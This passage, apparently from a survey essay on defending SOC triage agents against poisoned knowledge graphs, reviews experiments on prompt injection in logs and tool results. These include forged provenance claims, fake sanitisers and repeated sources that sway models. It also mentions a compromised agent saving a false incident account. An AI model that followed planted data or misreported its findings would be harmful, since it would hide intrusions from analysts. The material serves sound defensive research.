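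Software can avoid this mistake by storing the formula instead of a finished score. In the notation that El Amrani and Galárraga use, multiplication stands for edges used together and addition for alternatives. With *h* for the host name and *a* and *b* for the other two edges, the formula is *ha* + *hb*, which shows that both alternatives depend on *h*. *PAGR* (2026) notes that such formulas record how a result was derived without tying it to one way of expressing confidence. A SOC can apply the weakest-edge rule today and probabilities later, or recalculate when it stops trusting a source.

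The scores are still the weak point. In Qian's tests, language models' stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy, and few SOCs have enough checked cases to know whether a feed should be scored 0.6 or 0.8. The arithmetic is more useful for comparing paths than for estimating the chance of error.

### Earlier versions and signatures

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested whether agents can notice tampering when given an earlier snapshot of the graph alongside the current one. When the attacker had added a false sanitiser, which was missing from the earlier snapshot, the models flagged it as recent and suspicious. The researchers don't report how often this happened. A genuine new sanitiser would look just as recent, so a SOC would also need to know how often an agent flags legitimate additions.

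Showing the models a property's earlier values did almost nothing to stop them from accepting a false one. GPT-5-mini accepted the false values in 28 of 29 trials (96.6%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted them in all 30. The models treated the change as an ordinary update, which is reasonable because developers do fix flaws and record the fixes. An address that moves from a laptop to a scanner would look equally ordinary. The snapshots showed that the field had changed, but not who changed it or why.

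Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose that each query result include the author, time and origin of the last change. They argue that this would have exposed all five of their scenarios with added nodes, because the nodes came from an interactive session instead of the usual import. Each entry would also carry a signature linking its current state to an import, a code change or an administrator's action. An intruder who edits a field directly can't produce a valid signature for the new value, so the agent would receive that value marked as unverified.

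There is little evidence of working systems that protect provenance records from later changes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* compares many systems that record agents' actions and finds none that reports signatures or other protection of this kind. Anyone relying on such records therefore has to trust whoever holds the log. GraphRAGProv links graph edges to their source text but does not sign them.

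Even a complete implementation would establish only who wrote the data. *Stored Is Not Supported* explains that authentication does not show that the named party was honest, accurate or independent of other sources. If an intruder changes the inventory before the import, the import program signs a false edge, and an intruder who steals the signing key can forge entries that pass verification. A company that starts signing today would also have years of unsigned entries, and an agent that rejected them all would have little data left to use.

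### Do models heed source labels?

A company can use a source label as advice to the model, as information for the analyst, or as an input to a program that permits or blocks the agent's actions. Advice is the easiest to add, since it needs only a few extra words in the prompt. Recent experiments suggest that models respond to such advice, but not reliably.

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the label alone affects a model's choice of action. They gave five open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 450 tasks, each with enough good evidence to choose the right action. They then added a statement that pointed to a wrong action and changed only its label, from "trusted" to "untrusted". Changing the label altered the model's choice in 5.4% of cases.

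The label helped more when the prompt also contained a policy on which sources may determine an action. With the policy, the models' error rate was 6.7% without the added statement, 12.2% when the statement was labelled trusted and 9.5% when it was labelled untrusted, so the untrusted label removed about half of the extra errors. Without the policy, the error rate was 15.9% with the trusted label and 14.9% with the untrusted one, so the label alone made hardly any difference. The policy's benefit varied greatly between models. For statements labelled untrusted, it cut Mistral-Small-3.2's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7%, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did slightly worse with the policy.

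Untrusted data may also have more influence when better data is missing. In one task, a customer had asked for two bags, but an old preference listed four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers removed the current request, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. A SOC agent faces a similar situation when an unreliable source has an entry for an address and the inventory does not.

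These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested a much stronger one, Claude Opus 5, on an artificial task in which it had to report an item's colour code but could decline to answer. When a tool result contained a false code, the model reported it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the result also had ten extra fields, one of which marked the record as "unchecked".

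The extra fields made the model more hesitant about true records, and its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. This is a small study by one independent researcher, and the new format changed several things at once. The rates were also unstable, since the same test without labels gave 7 of 24 four days later. The study still shows that a warning label can reduce the number of correct answers a SOC gets without stopping the bad ones.

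The same study also bears on whether models trust tools more than text. In the first trials, the model adopted false codes from tool results but never from its own earlier statements. But when the prompt announced both a tool record and a text record in advance, the model adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials with the tool and in all 60 with the text. How the prompt introduces a record may therefore matter more than whether the record arrives through a tool or as text.

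### Familiar names and repeated claims

Models also favour some sources over others, whatever label the company attaches. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of texts with the same meaning but different named sources. Several models consistently favoured certain sources, and instructions to disregard the source were largely ineffective. Names resembling a known brand received similar treatment, which the researchers think impersonators could exploit. An attacker might benefit from a respected security company's reputation by giving a false feed a similar name.

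In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person or organisation. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. But when the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user. Repetition shifted the answers by 30 to 34 percentage points on average. When the table appeared once but listed two social media users as its sources, the shift was about 6 points and the models still favoured the government.

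If a query to a security graph returns the same claim three times, from three blogs that copied one another, the model may count them as separate evidence. Returning the claim once, with a list of its sources, probably does less harm and loses no provenance. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking. Extra training combined with such a prompt reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model.

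Results on ordinary question answering are mixed too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that information about a source's credibility helped models settle conflicts, though overall accuracy remained unsatisfactory.

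Attackers can imitate labels, which creates a further risk if the model heeds them. In the pasted-text tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, adding attacker-written references to supposed reviews and audits, a form of provenance, raised acceptance of the false sanitiser from 0% to 100% for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A label should therefore be trusted only if it is in a field that whoever supplied the data can't write to.

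### Labels for the analyst and for the retrieval program

An agent's explanation can show the analyst where each fact came from. In the scanner case, a supervisor who saw the note "added by an interactive session two days ago, no inventory entry" would probably question an explanation that otherwise seems sound. GraphRAGProv has an interface that highlights the text behind each edge, but El Amrani and Galárraga did not test whether people catch more errors with it. Showing sources also helps only if someone reads them. Microsoft's agent closes false positives without a required review, and in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn that people who must confirm many actions grow tired of checking them.

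A program can also apply labels before the model reads anything. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) factors each source's reliability score into document ranking, so documents from doubtful sources are less likely to reach the model. On 120 health documents, this reduced retrieval of planted texts and improved precision. The collection is tiny, and the method needs a reliability score for every source. Like AuthRank, it would rank a genuine first warning lower if it came from an unknown researcher.

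### Enforcing labels outside the model

Information-flow control takes the decision away from the model. A program tracks which data could have influenced an action and blocks the action if any of that data has the wrong label. Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES on this principle. It works as follows:

1. Whenever a tool returns data, a wrapper labels each field as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A second label lists who may read it.
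2. The program keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it by a fixed rule: T combined with T gives T, and any combination with U gives U. A single untrusted email therefore makes the conversation untrusted.
3. Any action that the model proposes inherits the conversation's label, because nobody can tell exactly which words influenced the model.
4. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, the program checks the label. If it is U, the program refuses, however convincing the model's reasons are.
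5. To keep the conversation trusted, FIDES replaces untrusted fields with the names of variables. The model can pass a variable to another tool, for example to forward an email, without reading its contents.
6. If the task requires the contents, a separate model without any tools reads them and puts its answer into a new variable, which is also untrusted.
7. The program can limit that answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. A policy may then allow the main model to act on it, because so short an answer can hardly carry an instruction.

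The main weakness of steps 1 to 4 is that an agent that reads anything from outside soon can't do anything important. Step 5 addresses this weakness.

### Security gained and functionality lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Attackers hid instructions in the data that the agents read. With GPT-4o, a basic agent without policy checks carried out 152 of the attackers' instructions. FIDES carried out 21 without the checks and none with them. The basic agent also carried out none when the program checked its actions, so the checks provide the guarantee and the variables mainly keep the agent useful.

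The cost shows in the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, without policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four areas fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. The paper's introduction puts the loss from the hiding mechanism at 6.3%, but the detailed results put it at 23.7 percentage points. Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, so the loss might be smaller with current models.

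Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Triage poses the same problem, since the agent has to read logs that an intruder may have written and then decide what to do. If logs count as untrusted and closing an alert counts as consequential, the program would send nearly every case to an analyst.

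Hiding data can also lead the agent to decide on incomplete evidence. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged by the amount alone and changed the password. The program allowed the change because the model had seen only trusted data.

The test is limited as evidence about poisoned graphs for two reasons. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly, but a SOC has to assign labels without knowing which fields attackers will use. The attacks also used instructions rather than false facts.

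The short answers in step 7 offer little protection against false facts. A single "yes" can't tell the agent to send files to an attacker, but it can be false. In the scanner case, the decision depends on whether the address belongs to the approved scanner, so a false "yes" is all the attacker needs. Costa and colleagues left the short-answer restriction out of their tests because most of the tasks did not require it. A SOC that wants protection from false facts would have to keep the U label on such an answer, however short it is.

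*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed eight papers on labelling, four of which label data or inputs. Labels with only two levels, trusted and untrusted, are easy to reason about but can't express the finer ranking that some rules need. For example, an inventory entry from last month and an anonymous blog post are both imperfect evidence of who owns an address, but few SOCs would want to treat them alike.

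### The scanner alert with labels

Suppose the company now records the source, author and dates of every edge. A program outside the model lets the agent close an alert as "approved scanner" only if the edge came from the inventory and the inventory confirmed it within the past 24 hours. Otherwise the case goes to an analyst. The result depends on how the edge for 10.20.4.17 became false:

| Cause of the false edge | What the record shows | Result |
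|---|---|---|
| An intruder wrote it to the graph | The author is an interactive session, and there is no inventory entry | An analyst gets the case |
| Merging software relied on the name "corp-scanner" in a log | The source is text that the visitor chose | An analyst gets the case |
| The scanner moved and the inventory import is late | A genuine inventory entry, three weeks old | An analyst gets the case |
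| An intruder changed the inventory before the import | A genuine import from today, with a valid signature | The agent closes the alert |

If the company only showed these records to the model as advice, the first three results would depend on whether the model followed them that night. Enforcement makes those results predictable, provided the intruder can't change the labels or the program that assigns them. The result in the last row is wrong either way, because the trusted source is itself compromised and nothing in the edge's record distinguishes it from a legitimate import.

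On most days, the rule would also send every alert from the real scanner to an analyst, because the company imports its inventory only once a month and no scanner edge would pass the 24-hour limit. A daily import would solve most of this. But when an administrator adds a new scanner by hand, the recorded author would still be an interactive session, so the scanner's first alerts would look just like the intruder's.

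## Restricting writes, cross-checking facts and limiting actions

A company that records who wrote each edge can also restrict who may write one. It can have the agent check an important edge against other records, and it can limit what the agent may do based on that edge. Restricting writes is the cheapest and most predictable of these measures, but false edges can still enter the graph in several ways.

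### Who may change the graph

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only access for the database sessions that agents use, in place of the shared login that let any user write to the graph. Their database, Neo4j, already has read-only roles, so an administrator typically needs to change only the connection settings. The database then rejects any command to add, alter or delete a record through the agent's tools. This restriction works equally well with every model and causes no false alarms. It also makes a stolen access token less useful, because the thief can only use it to read data.

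Import software and administrators still need to write to the graph, so the company has to limit their accounts separately. It could allow the account that loads public threat reports to add malware, domains and techniques, and allow only the inventory import to add ownership edges. A false blog post or a misread log entry then couldn't produce the edge (10.20.4.17, belongs to, approved scanner). The blog post could still produce a false edge about the attacker's own domain, because the threat-report account needs permission to add such edges.

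The company could require a second person to approve the most sensitive changes. This is feasible for approved scanners, since a company has few and seldom adds one, but nobody could review every write to a graph with millions of nodes. The reviewer sees the new value before any agent does, so this also covers altered fields, which models accepted even when they could see the earlier values. To give the reviewer something to compare the new value with, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, looking for a matching change in a linked system, such as a code commit for a repaired function. For a scanner, this could be a change ticket, though staff who move a scanner without filing one would cause false alarms.

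An audit log of every write can expose what these controls miss. The researchers would search it for nodes that came from an interactive session instead of the regular import, changes to security fields outside the normal repair process, and writes at unusual times or by unusual accounts. But the log helps only after a write has been made. Suppose an intruder adds the scanner edge at 2:00 and sets off an alert a minute later. An agent that, like Google's, waits five minutes and then investigates for one minute closes the case at 2:07. Someone who reads the log at 9:00 can delete the edge, but must also reopen the case.

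| Control | False edges it prevents or exposes | Routes that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only agent sessions | Any edge written through the agent's tools | Import software, administrators' accounts, false source records |
| Separate import accounts | Ownership edges made from threat reports or log text | False inventory entries, a stolen inventory account, false reports about new domains |
| Approval of sensitive changes | New or altered "approved" status | Fields that nobody listed as sensitive, changes the reviewer wrongly accepts |
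| Audit log | Unusual writes, after the event | Writes that look like a normal import |

Read-only access also stops agents from saving their verdicts, and some products depend on agents doing so. AgenticCyOps, the SOC architecture that Mitra and colleagues propose, sends updates to shared memory through a single path with a validation step. In one of their examples, a compromised agent tries to save a false account of an incident's cause, and the validation step rejects it because it doesn't match the incident's evidence. This check would not catch a verdict that follows from false evidence, such as a benign verdict based on the name "corp-scanner" in a log.

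### Telling the agent to doubt the data

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also strengthened the system prompt, telling the models to verify all tool responses independently and to treat outside data as possibly compromised. The models acknowledged these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. In the main test, the models had only one tool. If that was also the case here, they had no way to verify its responses independently.

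The researchers then tried questioning a model after its first answer. A general question asked whether any of the evidence could be unreliable. A more specific one named the false function and asked whether an attacker could have added it. They ran 30 trials per model and counted how often the model changed its mind or raised a concern about the data:

| Model | General question, false data | General question, clean data | Named function, data pasted into the prompt | Named function, data from a tool |
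|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.7% | 96.7% | 43.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 100% |

When asked the general question, the models flagged clean data exactly as often as false data. If one record in 1,000 is false, one flagged record in 1,000 is also false, so the flag doesn't help an analyst identify false records.

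Naming the function appears to work much better, but the researchers don't report how often it makes a model reject a genuine function. Asking whether an attacker added a particular record suggests that one did, and a model that always answered yes would score 100%. The researchers add that naming the function may have led the models to detect that the test tool's replies were fixed.

The question also requires someone to already suspect the right record. A SOC could have a program ask the question about every "approved scanner" edge, since those are obvious targets. Most of those edges are genuine, so whether this is worth doing depends on the false-alarm rate, which is missing.

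### A second source that contradicts the graph

Giving the agent a second source to check was more promising. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added a tool that searched the source code, which did not contain the sanitiser. With the graph alone, all three models accepted the sanitiser every time. With both tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never simply accepted it, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of eight valid trials. The most common response was to point out the conflict and recommend further investigation.

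The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals for the true acceptance rates are wide. The interval extends up to 31% for a model that accepted the claim in none of ten trials, and from 3% to 65% for GPT-5-mini. The main test counted answers that accepted the claim with caveats as trusting. If Sonnet's four mixed answers out of ten were all of this kind, counting them the same way would raise its rate from zero to 40%.

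This result differs from that of the earlier follow-up, in which the agent kept its conclusion despite finding no work record of the sanitiser. The sanitiser was missing from the second source in both tests, but its absence from the source code is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist. A function that runs must be in the source code, whereas teams often change code without filing a work record.

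Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after the search = odds before × P(nothing found if real) / P(nothing found if false)

Suppose the agent assigns a 95% probability (odds of 19 to 1) to the sanitiser being real, and a search for a nonexistent one always finds nothing. If 60% of real sanitisers have no work record, finding no work record lowers the odds to 19 × 0.6 = 11.4 to 1, or a probability of 92%. If a code search misses only 2% of real functions, an empty result lowers the odds to 19 × 0.02 = 0.38 to 1, or 28%.

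These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that the agent's excuse for the missing work record was partly reasonable, although Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues treat it as rationalisation. In practice, the agent needs a source that would almost certainly contain the fact if it were true.

SOCs have such sources for addresses. The network's address-lease record lists which device held each address and when. If it shows that an employee's laptop held 10.20.4.17 on the night of the alert, it contradicts the scanner edge. In practice, the contradiction may be less clear than the code search's definite "not found" result in this test, because lease records can have gaps and host names can be ambiguous.

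### What makes a second source independent

A second source is useful if the error or intruder that made the graph false would probably not have affected it too. This depends on where its data comes from and who can change it, so two tools that read the same database count as one source. For the scanner edge, the company might consider these:

| Second source | What it can expose | When it would repeat the error |
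|---|---|---|
| The inventory that feeds the graph | An edge written directly to the graph | The inventory entry is false or out of date |
| Program name in the server log | An intruder who didn't imitate the scanner | The intruder copied the scanner's name |
| Saved verdict on an earlier alert | Little | The earlier agent relied on the same edge |
| Address-lease record | A direct edit, a false inventory entry or an old address | The laptop imitates the scanner's hardware address, or the intruder controls the lease system |
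| The scanner's own job history | A login that no scheduled scan explains | The intruder controls the scanner or times the attack to match a scan |

The job history is probably the best source because it records whether the scanner tested the build server at that moment. The others show only who uses the address.

An attacker who knows about the cross-check may try to falsify both sources. In the source-code case, the attacker would have to add a dummy function to the repository, where Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues expect code review to make the change harder to hide. The attack remains possible but requires access to two systems with different protections.

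Honest errors make cross-checks more work. If two independent sources are each wrong 3% of the time, exactly one of them is wrong in 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 ≈ 5.8% of lookups, so 1,000 checks would produce about 58 conflicts without any attacker. A conflict also doesn't show which source is right. A SOC that compares its graph with a poorly maintained inventory may find so many conflicts that analysts stop taking them seriously.

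A program could make this comparison instead of the model, allowing the agent to close a scanner alert only if the lease record and the job history both match. The model then couldn't override a missing match.

### Agent-Lock

Some controls assume that the agent will sometimes be wrong and restrict what it can do. Addington (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, describes Agent-Lock, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions before other software carries them out. It works as follows:

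1. Before the model reads a log, the program removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction and labels each field with its source.
2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format, with the target, the supporting evidence and a way to undo the action.
3. The program compares the proposal with records of machines, users, maintenance periods and approved changes. A high-impact action also needs evidence from a source with a high enough trust score.
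4. Other rules cover sequences of actions. For example, more than three medium-risk actions within a minute require a person's decision, and the program blocks any sequence that would disconnect the SOC's monitoring or login systems.

The main rule is that the program never lets the agent shut down or isolate a Tier 0 machine. Tier 0 contains the machines whose loss would harm the company most, and the program treats any unknown machine as part of it. Addington proves that a false log record can't make the agent disrupt a Tier 0 machine. The proof is short because the rule depends only on the action and the target's tier, not on the log. It assumes that the tiers are correct and that the intruder can't change them. If the intruder relabels the build server as unimportant, the guarantee no longer applies.

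That is a weaker assumption than trusting the agent's whole graph, especially if the tiers come from a separate store. But the prototype updates its machine records hourly and caches tiers for up to an hour, so a correction might not take effect for almost two hours. Addington leaves testing with outdated machine records to future work.

The existing test covered only the third step, limiting actions, and ran 50 artificial incidents five times each. Without protection, a GPT-4 agent took the right action in 98% of genuine attacks, but took a harmful or incorrect action in 14% of unusual but harmless cases and 22% of cases with manipulated logs. With Agent-Lock, the agent took no harmful or incorrect action in either of those two groups and took the right action in 94% of genuine attacks. Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid actions and added an average delay of 54 milliseconds.

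Another result doesn't fit these figures. When Addington switched off the check on evidence sources, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded. Those eight alone would be 53% of the 15 cases with manipulated logs, yet the agent with no protection failed in only 22% of them. The check probably helps, but it is unclear how much.

Agent-Lock also changes each source's trust score over time:

new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

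The outcome is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad, and η sets how fast the score changes. If η is 0.1, one bad outcome lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.81, and one good outcome raises it to 0.91. This works if someone learns how the case turned out. When an agent wrongly closes an alert, often nobody finds out, so the false source's score may stay the same or even rise because the closure looked correct.

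Agent-Lock helps with the scanner's false alarm. When the real scanner tests the build server from its new address and the agent tries to isolate the server, Agent-Lock blocks the action because the server is in Tier 0. It would also block isolation if a real intruder were on the server. In the published procedure, a blocked action produces only an error and a log entry, so a SOC would probably want to add an alert to a person.

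Agent-Lock protects much less against the false edge that hides the intruder. Its published rules cover isolating machines, blocking addresses, revoking accounts, stopping processes and changing access rules, but not closing alerts.

### A closed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) restricts the agent further. The model can only block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or request a prepared script. It chooses an action and a target but never writes the command. A management program checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, then builds the command from a template and scans it for forbidden programs and dangerous characters.

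A proxy between this system and the model filters text in both directions. It uses a language model to check whether each incoming log contains an instruction, and it screens replies for personal data and details of the company's network.

To test the proxy, the researchers took 200 prompts based on public collections of attacks on language models and hid them in artificial log entries. The model alone recognised 25.0% of them as injections. The proxy raised this to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. These figures don't measure protection from false facts, because the prompts were requests and instructions. A log entry that only gives the false name "corp-scanner" would probably get through the proxy.

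The proxy also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because ordinary text requires three consecutive calls to a language model. At that speed, one request for each of 10,000 alerts would take the test machine about 39 hours. Using a smaller model as a first filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58.0% of the injections.

The researchers also ran three simulated attacks with 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. For password guessing, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. For a malicious program, it proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field. For the misuse of a valid account, it proposed four address blocks but never proposed disabling the account.

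Koutidis and colleagues count both mistakes as contained. They say the management program would have rejected the wrong process, although this test required manual approval and no command ran. Blocking the addresses was on the permitted list, but it would have left the intruder in control of the account. An action can be permitted, have a valid target and still be the wrong response. For example, if the graph lacks the scanner's new address, the agent could block the real scanner, because 10.20.4.60 is a valid address.

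### Separate roles in AgenticCyOps

Mitra and colleagues divide the work among four agents for monitoring, analysis, administration and reporting. Each agent can use only the tools for its phase, so the monitoring agent can read data from employees' machines but can't revoke accounts. Every request goes through a central host. Before an agent's conclusion moves to the next phase, a validation loop compares it with policy, past behaviour or other evidence.

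The evaluation of AgenticCyOps is a structural analysis that counts the places where one component accepts another's input without checking it independently. It finds 200 in a design where four agents can all reach 16 tools, 12 data stores and one another, and 56 in AgenticCyOps, a reduction of 72%. The size of that reduction depends on using the unrestricted design as the baseline. The evaluation also traces four attacks through AgenticCyOps on paper and concludes that three would fail within the first two steps. It did not run any attacks or measure the added delay.

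Separate roles limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they help less when every agent works properly from the same false record. Agents that validate a conclusion by querying the same graph find the same scanner edge and agree with the conclusion. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised validator or a poisoned policy store could defeat their checks.

| Design | Isolating the build server because the real scanner's edge is missing | Closing the intruder's alert because of a false edge |
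|---|---|---|
| Agent-Lock | Blocks it if the server's tier is correct | Published rules don't cover it |
| Constrained-action proxy | Isolation is not on the list, but blocking the real scanner's address is | Does not check whether the fact is true |
| AgenticCyOps | May catch it if the validators use an independent source | May catch it on the same condition |

All three designs focus on an agent that does too much, but a false edge that hides an intruder makes the agent do too little. The simplest addition would be to treat closing an alert as a high-impact action with its own evidence rules.

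### Human approval

Sending a case to an analyst helps only if the analyst can recognise the false fact. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of how analysts use an agent's work. Two doctoral students worked as analysts in a university SOC, where they built an agent that gathers evidence with read-only tools and drafts a report. Experienced analysts could then choose to use it on real alerts. Across 108 tickets, they kept at least part of the draft's text in 91%, its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%.

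These analysts changed some of the agent's verdicts, nearly always to a less serious one. They closed as harmless 26 of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain and seven of the 30 it called malicious. They raised a verdict only twice. The published counts also imply that they accepted the agent's verdict on all 38 alerts it called harmless and closed them.

This pattern doesn't prove over-reliance, because most alerts are harmless, nobody planted errors, and all 38 verdicts of "harmless" may have been correct. But an attacker who uses a false edge in the graph to hide an attack needs the agent to return that same verdict, and the study includes no case of an analyst overturning one.

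The analysts did correct some mistakes. In one case, the agent wrote as if a malware sample mentioned in an alert's reference material were on the machine, and the analyst closed the alert as harmless. Local knowledge also helped with 15 alerts about a tunnelling service that students commonly run on this network. An analyst who knew that the scanner had moved last week could catch a stale edge in the same way. However, an intruder who used the same tunnelling service might benefit because analysts expect it to be harmless.

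Analysts didn't trust the agent's written summaries of database results, even when they were correct, and used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the original pages, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about two months. Banstola and colleagues conclude that analysts need evidence they can verify quickly. A screenshot is good evidence that the model didn't invent a result, but the result can still be false if the inventory entry on the page was poisoned.

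In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 58 non-experts with and without help from a language model. With help, participants raised fewer false alarms in phishing detection and missed fewer attacks in intrusion detection. However, they accepted confident advice more readily whether or not it was correct, so they made more errors when the advice was confident but wrong. A poisoned graph could easily lead an agent to give such advice, because the false record would be clear and show no sign of doubt. The 24 people in the intrusion task each judged only two samples with help, and none was a professional analyst.

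Having the agent express uncertainty may not solve the problem. In 26 of the university's 108 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. If a later agent retrieves such a report as a precedent, it gets the conclusion without that statement.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies measure how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly when one kind of error does more harm than the other. No published experiment appears to have given professional SOC analysts deliberately false advice from an agent, so it is not known how often they would catch a poisoned verdict.

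### Delay, false alarms and avoided harm

According to Tsegai and colleagues, analysts face tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible share are real compromises. Having people approve 10,000 closures at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or more than 100 eight-hour shifts. A company can't staff that, but it may be able to review the closures that depend on an "approved" edge and concern an important machine. Forty of those a day would take three hours and 20 minutes.

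A simple comparison shows when such a review is worthwhile:

p × q × H > c

Here p is the probability that the closure is wrong, q is the probability that the reviewer notices, H is the harm avoided and c is the cost of the review. If a review costs $10, the harm avoided is $1 million and the reviewer catches half of the wrong closures, the review pays for itself when more than one closure in 50,000 is wrong. If the reviewer sees only the agent's explanation and the same false edge, q may be close to zero, and the review then costs more than it saves at almost any p. Showing the reviewer the lease record and the scanner's job history could therefore help more than adding reviewers.

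Waiting an hour before closing an alert does little harm compared with closing it wrongly, which might give an intruder months of access. *CORTEX (2025)* cites an IBM report's figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach.

Waiting before containment can do much more harm. Mitra and colleagues write that attackers now cross networks in under 30 minutes, although the title of the news report they cite gives an average of 62 minutes. If an analyst takes 15 minutes to approve an isolation, the intruder gets a quarter to a half of the time needed to reach other machines. Isolating the build server immediately avoids this delay, but if the decision is based on a stale edge, it could stop the company's releases unnecessarily.

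The company can reduce this conflict by letting the agent take a smaller, reversible step while an analyst decides. For example, the agent could block the suspicious address from reaching the build server for one hour. If the address belongs to the real scanner, the company misses a scan it can repeat later. If it belongs to an intruder, the block cuts off that connection without stopping the server. An intruder who has already moved to another machine could still reach the server from there, so the analyst can't leave the decision until morning.
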